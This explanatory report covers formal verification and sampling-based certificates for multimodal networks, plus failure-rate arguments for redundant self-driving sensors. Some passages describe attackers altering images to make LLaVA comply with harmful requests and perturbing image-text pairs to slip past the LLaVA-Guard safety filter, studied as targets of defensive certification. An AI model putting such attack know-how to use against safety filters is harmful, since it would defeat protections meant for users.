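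A query can include several copies of one network, so it can express the mixed difference. Four copies would receive the original pair, the pair with a new image, the pair with a new text, and the pair with both. The verifier would then check whether their scores can produce a mixed difference larger than B. Specifying that the copies are identical lets the verifier reuse results from one copy on the others.

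These conditions consist of arithmetic and comparisons joined by "and" and "or". They can easily express that two measurements differ by at most 0.1, but they can't express that a caption describes a picture unless someone supplies a network or formula that checks this.

Roy and colleagues also address rounding. Many verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a special number type that lets users explicitly permit exact arithmetic in a query and accept that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network. Rounding matters most when the margin is close to zero.

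### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The 2026 competition tested 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. Eight teams had competed on 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

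| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Generator of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Power grid controller | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Multimodal network | not stated | not stated | 0 | 50 | 50 |

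α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both found counterexamples to all 50 properties in smart_turn_multimodal_2026, the one benchmark with "multimodal" in its name. This shows that verifiers can already process queries about such a network, but not that they can prove anything about it. The competition's organisers had not yet obtained a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear whether the counterexamples involved changes to more than one modality.

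Verifiers can already answer queries about several networks on a small scale. The new benchmark isomorphic_acasxu_2026 is based on small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, and it is available only in VNN-LIB 2.0. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of the benchmark's problems, proving 46 and finding counterexamples to 4.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is large, but it consists mostly of simple operations, and some of its verification problems vary only a single pixel. The road-image generator has just five inputs: the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. Multiplication doesn't make proof impossible, since the power grid networks include quadratic and trigonometric functions.

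The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers. They classify images of 32 by 32 pixels, and their accuracy without any attack is only about 60 percent. The problems allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 problems within the time limit of 100 seconds each. The benchmark excludes images that a basic method could verify, so these were the harder cases.

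Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result needs caution because the benchmark's creators had also removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so there may be no known counterexample to expose a wrongly reported proof. On other benchmarks, the organisers recorded ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples for ACT, against one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck.

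Weaker checks can be applied to larger transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether small changes to the internal representation of text in GPT-2, a 12-layer language model with 124 million parameters, can change the predicted next token. The method estimates a range for the outputs and widens it by a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, random samples and attacks contradicted some of the results. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed those contradictions in 450 tests, but at one size of change it also reduced the share of inputs that passed from 54 to 40 percent. Because the multiplier was chosen to fit tests, passing is strong evidence but not a proof.

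GPT-2 handles only text and is small by current standards. Qwen3-VL-8B, the open vision-language model from the earlier safety tests, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 65 times as many as GPT-2 and 100,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers.

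## What can certificates based on random sampling guarantee for several inputs?

Randomized smoothing can certify models that are too large for neural network verifiers, because it needs only the model's answers. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and uses the vote count to calculate how far the input could change without changing that answer. The computation required depends on the number of runs, so the method works for any model that someone has the resources to run thousands of times. It can also alter several inputs at once.

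### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the best-known version, for image classifiers, in 2019. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe the procedure in these steps:

1. Make n copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on the copies and count the answers.
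3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. This limit allows for luck in the sampling, and the chance that it is too high is at most α.
4. If p is above 0.5, certify the answer for all changes smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no certificate.

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

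The radius is calculated for the worst case. Changing the image by a distance r shifts the distribution of noisy copies by r, but the old and new distributions still overlap. The winning answer's share of the vote falls fastest if the model gives that answer only on the side of the distribution that the change moves away from. Even then, a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the new copies gets the old answer, and this share stays above half until r reaches the radius. The proof requires no assumptions about the model's layers or sensitivity.

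With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives p = 0.9993 and a radius of about 1.6. A unanimous vote of 100 gives p = 0.933 and a radius of 0.75, because so few votes can't rule out an occasional different answer. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.6 covers a change of 1/255 in every colour value of a 224 by 224 image, but not a single pixel turning from black to white, which is a change of √3, or about 1.73.

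The certificate is also useful when someone may already have tampered with the image. If the received image has a certified radius of 1.6 and the original is less than 1.6 away from it, the model would have given the same answer for the original.

### Certifying a chatbot's answers

A chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, so no single wording is likely to make up a majority. Seferis and colleagues solve this by having a second model sort the answers into classes. They tested LLaVA 1.6 on harmful requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. Each request came with an image that an attacker could alter to make the model comply. They added noise to the image, left the request unchanged, and used the language model Gemma 2 to label each response harmful or harmless.

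With 100 noisy copies, the average radius was about 60 percent of the radius with 1,000 copies and half of that with 10,000. On four A100 graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. One of the plotted requests got no certificate because most of LLaVA's responses to it were harmful.

Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius is still valid when the second model, which judges the responses, makes mistakes less than half the time. But they assume that it is equally likely to mislabel harmless and harmful responses. One-sided errors can break the guarantee. Suppose only 40 percent of the responses are harmless, and the second model labels all of those correctly but also labels 40 percent of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 40 + 24 = 64 percent of the responses harmless, so the certificate is based on a harmless majority that doesn't exist.

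This certificate covers changes to the image for one fixed request, so rewording the request requires a new certificate. Seferis and colleagues leave changes to the text for future work because words have no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise.

### Keeping random pieces of each input

Deleting random parts of an input works for almost any modality. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) divides each modality into elements, such as pixels or video frames. It keeps a fixed number of random elements from each modality, runs the model on them, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer.

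Suppose an attacker replaces r of the n elements in one modality, and MMCert keeps k. The probability that a sample contains none of the replaced elements is

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. MMCert draws from each modality independently, so the probability that a sample contains no replaced elements from any modality is the product of these fractions. Call this product ρ.

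Samples without replaced elements are the same before and after the attack, so the model's answers to them can't change. In the worst case, all the other samples switch from the winning answer to the runner-up. The winner then loses at most 1 − ρ and the runner-up gains at most 1 − ρ. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the answer is therefore certain to survive if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − ρ),

where p_A is a lower limit on the winner's probability and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's.

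Wang and colleagues tested this on RAVDESS, which contains recordings of actors expressing emotions. The model has to classify each 3.6-second clip as one of seven emotions. The table shows the calculation for an attacker who replaces eight frames in each modality.

| | Video | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in the clip | 108 | 79,380 | |
| Frames kept | 5 | 1,000 | |
| Frames replaced | 8 | 8 | |
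| Probability that a sample has no replaced frames | 0.675 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Lead required | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

An answer with a lead of 0.7 would pass the separate tests for video and audio but fail the joint test. The joint requirement is slightly less than 0.84, the sum of the separate requirements, because a sample with replaced frames in both modalities counts only once.

MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40 percent of the test clips under these conditions. The baseline, which pools all the frames and keeps 3,000 at random, certified none. The baseline keeps about 3.8 percent of each modality, while MMCert keeps 4.6 percent of the video and 1.3 percent of the audio. So MMCert's samples are slightly more likely to contain a replaced video frame but much less likely to contain a replaced audio frame.

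The comparison also depends on the number of votes. The pooled method needs a lead of about 0.92, but with only 100 votes per clip, MMCert's formula can't prove that the winner's probability is above 0.915, even if the vote is unanimous. More votes might have let the pooled method certify some clips.

The same limit explains why MMCert certified nothing when the attacker could replace ten frames in each modality. Adding or deleting ten frames does less damage than replacing them, and the required lead is smaller.

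| Change to each modality | Lead required | Clips certified |
|---|---|---|
| 8 frames replaced | 0.78 | more than 40% |
| 10 frames added | 0.78 | more than 40% |
| 10 frames deleted | 0.46 | more than 60% |
| 10 frames replaced | 0.93 | 0% |

A unanimous vote of 1,000 would certify ten replacements. But if the attacker can replace 12 frames in each modality, ρ falls below one half and the required lead exceeds 1, so no number of votes would certify the result. The only remedy is to keep fewer frames, which makes the emotion harder to recognise.

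The audio part of the guarantee is very weak. At 22,050 audio frames per second, eight frames last less than 0.4 milliseconds. An attacker who adds a faint hum to the whole recording changes far more than eight frames.

### Labelling every pixel of a road

Wang and colleagues also applied MMCert to finding the drivable road in the KITTI Road dataset. The model receives a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels, and labels every pixel of the colour image as road or not. MMCert decides each pixel's label by a separate vote. A statistical correction limits the chance of wrongly certifying even one pixel in an image to 0.1 percent.

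MMCert certified better results than the pooled method for every combination of changes in the test. It did best when it kept fewer pixels from the modality that the attacker could change more. Suppose an attacker can replace 10 colour pixels and 40 depth pixels. If MMCert keeps 5,000 pixels of each, 58 percent of samples contain no replaced pixels. If it keeps 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels, 75 percent do.

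### Turning and moving a car

Physical changes often affect all the sensors at once. When the car ahead turns by a few degrees, thousands of pixels and lidar points change together, and the combined change is far larger than an ordinary smoothing radius covers. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits the range of angles into small steps, certifies each step separately, and uses the weakest result for the whole range.

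COMMIT adds bell-curve noise to both the camera image and the lidar points. A detector returns numbers, such as its confidence that there is a car ahead, so COMMIT takes the median over the noisy copies instead of a majority vote. Suppose the image changes by at most M₁ within a step and the lidar points by at most M₂, and the noise levels are σ₁ and σ₂. The combined shift, in standard deviations, is

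√((M₁/σ₁)² + (M₂/σ₂)²).

Because each change is divided by its own noise level, the result doesn't depend on either sensor's units. For example, if the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the shift is 1. The median confidence score after the change is then at least the 16th percentile of the scores before it.

The formula allows more noise for one sensor than for the other, but Huang and colleagues used the same level for both in their main experiments. They tested 62 simulated scenes in which the car ahead could turn by up to 30 degrees either way, and 62 in which its distance could vary from 10 to 15 metres. They split the angles into steps of 0.1 degrees and the distances into steps of 1 centimetre, with 1,000 noisy copies per step. The certificates hold at 95 percent confidence, assuming that within each step no two inputs differ more than the two at its ends. Tests on the images supported this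 assumption, but Huang and colleagues did not prove it.

The table shows the percentage of scenes with a certificate for the full range. "Detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8. "Located" means the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than half of their combined volume.

| Model | Sensors | Turning: detected | Turning: located | Distance: detected | Distance: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
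| MonoCon | camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CLOCs was the only model with certificates in all four columns, so combining sensors can help considerably. But the camera-only model had more certified detections than CLOCs when the car turned, and FocalsConv had no certified detections when the distance changed. For turns of up to 20 degrees, the lidar-only model's location of the car was certified in every scene, compared with 69.4 percent of scenes for CLOCs.

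A missing certificate doesn't always mean that the model fails. When the distance varied between 10 and 12 metres, FocalsConv had certified detections in only 4.8 percent of scenes, but attacks on the smoothed model failed in 96.8 percent. But attacks on FocalsConv's ability to locate a turning car succeeded in every scene once turns of 15 degrees were allowed.

Smoothing can also make a model worse. For turns of up to 20 degrees, the original CLOCs detected the car in every scene under attack, but the smoothed version detected it in only half.

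### Changing image and text together

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify a safety filter against an attacker who can change both the image and the text. They add Gaussian noise to the image and replace random tokens in the text, then count how often the filter flags the noisy pair as unsafe.

Separate certificates for the image and the text provably don't combine into a joint one. The worst-case filter flags the noisy pairs that the attack makes relatively less likely, but not those it makes more likely. The attack changes each pair's likelihood by the product of the text's and the image's likelihood ratios. Separate limits on the two ratios can't generally replace a limit on that product.

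For example, suppose the text noise produces version a or version b, each with probability 0.5. An attacker changes the text so that these probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75, and also changes the image by one standard deviation of its noise. If the filter flags 90 percent of the noisy pairs before the attack, the theorem gives these limits.

| Change | Smallest possible share still flagged |
|---|---|
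| Text only | 0.85 |
| Image only | 0.61 |
| Both, bounding the text change first and then the image change | 0.51 |
| Both, calculated jointly | 0.56 |

If the filter's cut-off is 0.6, both separate certificates succeed, but the joint change could still make the filter fail. Bounding one change after the other gives a valid but unnecessarily loose bound, because no single filter is the worst case for both steps. With a cut-off of 0.55, only the joint calculation would prove that the filter still works.

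Delattre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that checks content against a safety policy. They selected 400 image-text pairs from a collection of hateful memes. LLaVA-Guard had judged the image and the text in each pair safe separately but unsafe together. The attacker could change the image and add tokens to the end of the text.

The next table gives averages for the roughly 100 pairs that at least one method could certify. The joint method's image radius allows for one added token.

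| Certificate | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

Covering both modalities therefore weakened the guarantee only slightly in this test. But the guarantee shrinks quickly as the attacker gets more freedom. With three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, the method certified 38 percent of the pairs, and with five or more tokens it certified almost none. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the joint method covered only 0.33 tokens on average. Certifying each pair took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

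These results rely on a very low cut-off. The smoothed filter classifies a pair as unsafe if more than 0.0046 percent of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, are flagged. In attacks on 20 pairs within the certified limits, about 74 percent of the noisy copies were classified as safe on average. The certificate still held, but a majority vote would have let many of these pairs through. The low cut-off also makes false alarms more likely. Even if no copy of a harmless pair were flagged, it would take about 100,000 copies to show with 99 percent confidence that the pair is below the cut-off.

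A version of MMCert certified none of these pairs, however much of each input it kept. Removing random pieces often destroys the combination that makes a pair harmful. If the harm depends on one word and one patch of the picture, and each has a 5 percent chance of being kept, both appear in only 0.25 percent of the samples. Joint sampling covers interactions between the inputs only when the random removal leaves them intact.

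LLaVA-Guard only has to choose between safe and unsafe. Certifying a whole system, including fusion, text generation and instruction following, is still challenging, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

### Certifying a change of meaning

A certificate for a small pixel radius doesn't cover a change such as a dumpling with a different shape. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) certify such changes for CLIP models, using an exact formula instead of random sampling. CLIP models turn images and texts into vectors of length 1 and choose the label whose vector is closest to the image's.

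The user describes the change with two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The vectors of the two prompts define a plane. The method rotates the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane and leaves the rest unchanged. At angle φ, the lead of one label over another is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are known numbers. Solving for zero gives every angle at which the two labels could swap places. For one photograph of gyoza, the label stayed the same for 77 percent of the way to "triangular" and then changed to samosa.

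The formula is exact for the rotated vector, but a real photograph of a triangular gyoza may have a different vector. Yang and colleagues compared their results with sequences of images that showed the intended changes. For the colour of cars, the share of the path on which the label stayed the same differed from the share in the image sequences by 11.3 percentage points on average, compared with 32.8 points for a method that draws a straight line between two images. For the viewpoint of aircraft, the difference was still 26.8 points.

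The user can allow for a mismatch of up to δ between the calculated vector and the real one. The label is then certain only where its lead over each rival is greater than δ times the distance between the two labels' vectors. Yang and colleagues tested a range of values for δ but did not measure how large it needs to be for real images. The certificate covers only one kind of change to the image at a time, and no changes to the label texts.

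### Stable answers and safe answers

The joint sampling certificates treat the model as one block and bound the effect of changing all its inputs together. This avoids the main difficulty with separate proofs, since it doesn't require adding up separate limits or bounding the mixed difference.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. If a company certifies a model with 10,000 noisy copies and then answers customers with a single ordinary run, the certificate doesn't cover those answers. Using the smoothed model requires many runs per question, and the noise may reduce accuracy.

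A sampling certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. With α = 0.001, up to one in 1,000 attempts produces a false certificate through bad luck. These chances add up when a larger proof relies on several certificates. If ten components each have a certificate with α = 0.001, the chance that at least one certificate is false can be as high as 1 percent.

Even a correct certificate shows only that an answer is stable. If a model consistently tells people to drink bleach, smoothing can certify that answer. Wang and colleagues therefore call an answer "certifiably robust" only if it is both stable and correct. They can check correctness because their test clips have known labels, but the correct answer for a new input may be unknown. Delattre and colleagues also warn against mistaking their certificates for complete safety guarantees.

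A stable verdict can be a mistake when a small change should alter the answer. In the earlier example of a railing at a cliff edge, it is safe to stand "behind" the railing but not "beyond" it. A certificate that covers replacing any one word would guarantee the same verdict for both questions, so one verdict would have to be wrong. Delattre and colleagues found that changing one or two tokens was often enough to switch LLaVA-Guard's verdict between safe and unsafe, and some of those switches may have been right. They certify only "unsafe" verdicts, so a verdict that is too stable causes a false alarm, not a missed hazard.

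## When may the failure rates of separate sensors be multiplied?

Certificates based on random sampling cover changes within stated limits. A carmaker also has to show how rarely a car's sensors fail in ordinary traffic, where nobody sets such limits. The best-known argument for showing this by assessing each sensor system separately comes from Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Mobileye tests a camera system and a radar-lidar system separately, then multiplies their failure rates. If each system misses a dangerous object in 1 of 10,000 encounters and the misses are independent, both miss the same object in 1 of 100 million encounters.

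### Mobileye's argument

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) first considered how much driving it would take to test a whole car. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of driving and wanted dangerous sensing errors to occur at most once per billion hours. A car that fails exactly once per billion hours on average has a 37 percent chance of driving a billion hours without a failure, so even a failure-free test of that length would be weak evidence that a car fails less often. It would take 3.3 million cars a year to drive that many hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below p per hour takes about 3/p hours without a failure.

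Their alternative uses three subsystems with different technologies and follows the majority. A subsystem can make two kinds of dangerous error. It can miss a danger, or it can report a danger that does not exist, which they call a ghost. They call two subsystems one-sided c-approximately independent if

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs).

If c is 1, the errors coincide no more often than independent errors would. If c is 10, they may coincide up to ten times as often. The definition sets no lower limit, because errors that coincide less often than chance only make the car safer.

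The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, both members of any given pair miss with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, so the majority misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the total probability of error is at most 6cp². For a target of one in a billion with c = 1, each subsystem may fail once in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore expected on the order of 100,000 hours of data to be enough. The amount of data needed grows with the square root of c, so c = 100 would require ten times as much.

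Mobileye's current design has two channels instead of three. One development car drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. Prototypes that combine both channels were driving in Israel by April 2022, according to Israel Hayom's *Mobileye hits major milestone en route to self driving taxis in Israel* (2022). Mobileye describes the combined system's probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' probabilities. In *True Redundancy*, the company estimates that validating a channel takes tens of thousands of hours of data, while a system that fuses its sensors first would need hundreds of millions of hours for each software update.

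Those figures fit the rule of thumb. About 30,000 hours without a failure support a rate of one in 10,000 hours, and about 300 million hours support a rate of one in 100 million. Weast (2020) uses the same two rates in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time.

Two channels can't form a majority when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, the miss rates multiply but the false alarm rates add. Two channels that each report a nonexistent danger once in 10,000 hours together cause a false alarm about once in 5,000 hours. Weast considers false alarms mainly a matter of comfort, provided other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were more worried, since braking hard at high speed for no reason can cause a crash if another car is close behind.

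### A small correlation cancels most of the benefit

For two channels with the same failure probability p and a correlation ρ between their failures,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The table shows the result when each channel fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters.

| Correlation ρ | Joint failures per 100 million encounters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 101 |
| 0.25 | 2,501 |
| 0.6 | 6,000 |
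| 1 | 10,000 |

With a correlation of 0.6, both channels fail in about 6 of 100,000 encounters, which is 6,000 times the rate if their failures were independent. When one channel fails, the other also fails about 60 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent under independence.

The term with ρ is the counterpart of the mixed difference, because separate tests measure p for each channel but leave ρ unknown.

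Multiplying hourly failure rates requires accounting for how long failures last, because two failures in the same hour do joint harm only if they overlap. Suppose each of two channels fails independently once in 10,000 hours and each failure lasts t hours. Overlaps then begin about 2t/10,000² times per hour. This is about once in 180 billion hours if failures last one second, and once in 5 million hours if they persist unnoticed for ten hours, as a dirty lens might. Weast's figure of 100 million hours, which comes from multiplying 10,000 by 10,000, therefore understates the time between overlaps for brief failures and greatly overstates it for persistent ones.

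### Conditions that affect both channels

Failures can be correlated even if neither channel influences the other. Suppose each channel misses 1 percent of objects in light and 40 percent in darkness, and half of encounters happen in light and half in darkness.

| | Light | Darkness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each channel misses | 1% | 40% | 20.5% |
| Both miss | 0.01% | 16% | 8.0% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives 20.5% × 20.5% = 4.2%, about half the true joint rate of 8.0%, because darkness raises both channels' miss rates. The channels are independent only within each condition, so the correct procedure is to multiply the miss rates within each condition and then average the products.

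Rare conditions can cause much larger errors in the calculation. Suppose each channel misses one object in a million under normal conditions but 1 percent of objects in a condition that accounts for 1 percent of encounters. Each channel's average miss rate is about 1 in 10,000, so multiplying the averages predicts a joint miss in about 1 of 100 million encounters. The true rate is about 1 in a million, and almost all of those misses happen in the rare condition.

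If the channels have opposite weaknesses, multiplying their average failure rates overestimates how often both fail. Suppose the second channel misses 40 percent of objects in light and 1 percent in darkness. Its average is still 20.5 percent, but now only 0.4 percent of objects are missed by both channels in either condition. This is the argument for using different kinds of sensor. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors.

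Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defended their assumption by arguing that bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but probably not in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they argued that it makes a camera miss objects and a lidar report objects that aren't there, and their analysis counts these two kinds of error separately. They added that the lidar's warnings would slow the car down, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

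Some causes affect only one kind of sensor. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) gives the examples of a power transformer that disturbs a radar and sudden brightness that blinds a camera as the car comes out from under a bridge. The argument about fog is weaker. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that fog also reduces a lidar's range and point density, so a lidar can miss objects too. Differences in physics are a good reason to expect a low c, but they aren't enough to determine its value.

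Designers should also consider shared weaknesses when they group sensors. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) warn that radar and lidar can both fail to recognise a stationary object because their algorithms struggle to separate it from the background. If both missed the object, they would outvote the camera in a majority vote among the three sensors. Mobileye's design puts radar and lidar in the same channel, so the camera channel can still make the car brake.

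### Separately built systems often fail together

Programs written by different people to the same specification can still fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 such programs in 1986 to check whether they failed independently, as software engineers had hoped. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

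Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, asked the same question about neural networks. They first calculated how much independence would reduce the amount of test data needed. In their most favourable case, showing that perception errors cause at most one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres takes 1.5 trillion labelled images if the system is tested as a whole.

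With two independent subsystems, each needs only the square root of that probability, or about one failure in 71,000 kilometres. This reduces the data needed for one test by a factor of about 71,000. Using separate data for each subsystem halves that factor, and the stricter confidence level that two tests require lowers it further, to about 28,700. The developer then needs 52 million images, but 37 billion if the correlation is just 0.01.

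Gottschalk and colleagues then trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The table gives the correlation between the two networks' errors.

| How the networks differed | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, design and method of setting initial weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Different design | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
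| All three different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only separate training data made a clear difference. The researchers also tried penalising the networks for making the same mistakes. On letters, a strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 percent.

Image difficulty explained only part of the correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. Errors remained correlated within every group, with correlations ranging from about 0.25 where the networks were least certain to almost 1 where they were most certain.

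Giving the networks different inputs helped more. In another experiment, five networks classified three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle, as a toy version of different sensors. The average correlation fell to 0.24. At least three of the five networks were right 82 percent of the time, compared with the 90 percent expected if they failed independently.

These results show that independence can't be assumed, but they are a poor estimate of the correlation between sensor failures in cars. The toy sensors are five views of the same digits, and the test set has only 2,000 examples. The individual networks were wrong on 18 to 30 percent of them, and errors that frequent may be correlated differently from failures that happen once in 10,000 encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the findings do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

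Their other objection doesn't depend on the experiments. Showing that a correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system. Running both channels through 30,000 encounters without a joint failure supports only a joint failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million such encounters.

Looking only at one channel's failures does not avoid the problem. In a million encounters, the camera channel would fail about 100 times. If the radar-lidar channel worked every time, that would limit its failure rate in those cases to about 3 percent, and the joint rate to about 3 in a million. Counting a million encounters without a joint failure gives the same limit. Testing the channels separately requires fewer encounters only if some other argument establishes that their failures are nearly independent.

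### Faults that redundancy does not catch

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into five categories by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They consider it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when sunlight blinds a camera and leaves the radar unaffected. This assumption can be wrong for calibration faults, software faults and combined faults.

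Calibration faults are hard to notice because each sensor still appears to work normally. If vibration turns a camera slightly, its pictures remain sharp but every object appears in the wrong direction. Software faults include delayed and frozen data. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.8 seconds misplaces a stationary obstacle by 16 metres relative to the car. If both channels use the same faulty clock, both can make this error and still agree.

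A cracked lens can let in moisture, which scatters light in complicated ways. This combined fault may look like ordinary clutter, and a detector designed for single faults may miss it. A calculation that treats the crack and the moisture as independent rare events may also be wrong, because the crack makes the moisture more likely.

Possenti and colleagues also released 94 routines that add simulated faults to recorded data, with 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. These routines can show how a channel reacts to a fault but not how often both channels fail together. They process each sensor's data separately, and the researchers have not calibrated the severity levels against real damaged sensors.

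The step that combines the channels can also undo their redundancy. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a collision involving Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The radar correctly located the car ahead, but Openpilot caused the collision by giving priority to a wrong camera estimate. Its rules ignored any vehicle ahead if the camera's confidence was below 50 percent. Under such a rule, the whole system misses the vehicle whenever the camera does, however reliable the radar is.

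### Separate channels or early fusion

Separate channels limit how far a fault can spread. Mud on a camera lens can ruin the output of a network that relies on all the sensors together, as Weast points out, but it does not affect a separate radar-lidar channel. Updates are also easier, because a new camera network requires new tests of only the camera channel. However, the estimate of c may need rechecking, because the channels' failures may become more alike if developers retrain both on the same scenes.

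Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, adds that a car with separate channels can continue driving after one of them fails. It then has no redundancy until the failed channel recovers. If the remaining channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during ten minutes of driving is about 1 in 60,000. This equals the risk from roughly 1,700 hours of driving with both channels, if their joint failure rate really is one in 100 million hours.

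Early fusion can act on evidence that is too weak for either channel alone. Suppose a channel reports a pedestrian only if its data are at least 50 times as likely with a pedestrian present as without one. A faint shape in the camera image gives a ratio of 10, and so does a weak radar echo, so neither channel reports a pedestrian. If the two signals are independent given what is on the road, their combined ratio is 10 × 10 = 100, and a fused system with the same threshold would brake.

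This multiplication also requires independence, but a network trained on both inputs can learn how much the two clues overlap. However, developers then can't derive the fused system's failure rate from separate tests. The certificates for camera-lidar fusion in the previous section covered only specific movements of one car, not the full variety of traffic.

A designer can use both approaches by keeping the two separate channels, adding a fused one, and having the car brake if any of the three reports a danger. The fused channel can't increase the number of missed dangers, so any limit on misses proved for the two separate channels still holds. It adds false alarms, which need their own limit.

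### Evidence for a stated degree of independence

A claim that two channels are "independent" is too vague to test. A useful claim gives a number for a stated condition, for example that in heavy rain both channels miss an object at most five times as often as independence predicts. It also lists what the channels share, such as power, clocks, maps, calibration procedures and training data.

Werling and colleagues show how to look for common causes systematically. Engineers list the factors that might affect each sensor, such as rain or an object's size, and vary them in planned experiments on a test track. Factors that affect several sensors deserve special attention, even if they affect each one only weakly, because they can make redundant sensors fail together.

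Varying one factor at a time can miss a dangerous combination. In a simulated example, the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle depends partly on the vehicle's angle, a, and on the car's own speed, s. Each is either −1 (low) or +1 (high), and the relevant terms are

−2a + 3s − 2as.

At low speed, −2a and −2as cancel, so changing the angle has no effect. At high speed, changing the angle from low to high reduces the result by 8, so the mixed difference for angle and speed is −8. A plan with 100 experiments that changed one factor at a time from the low setting could not measure this difference and missed the effect of the angle. A plan with 96 experiments that covered every combination of four factors detected both.

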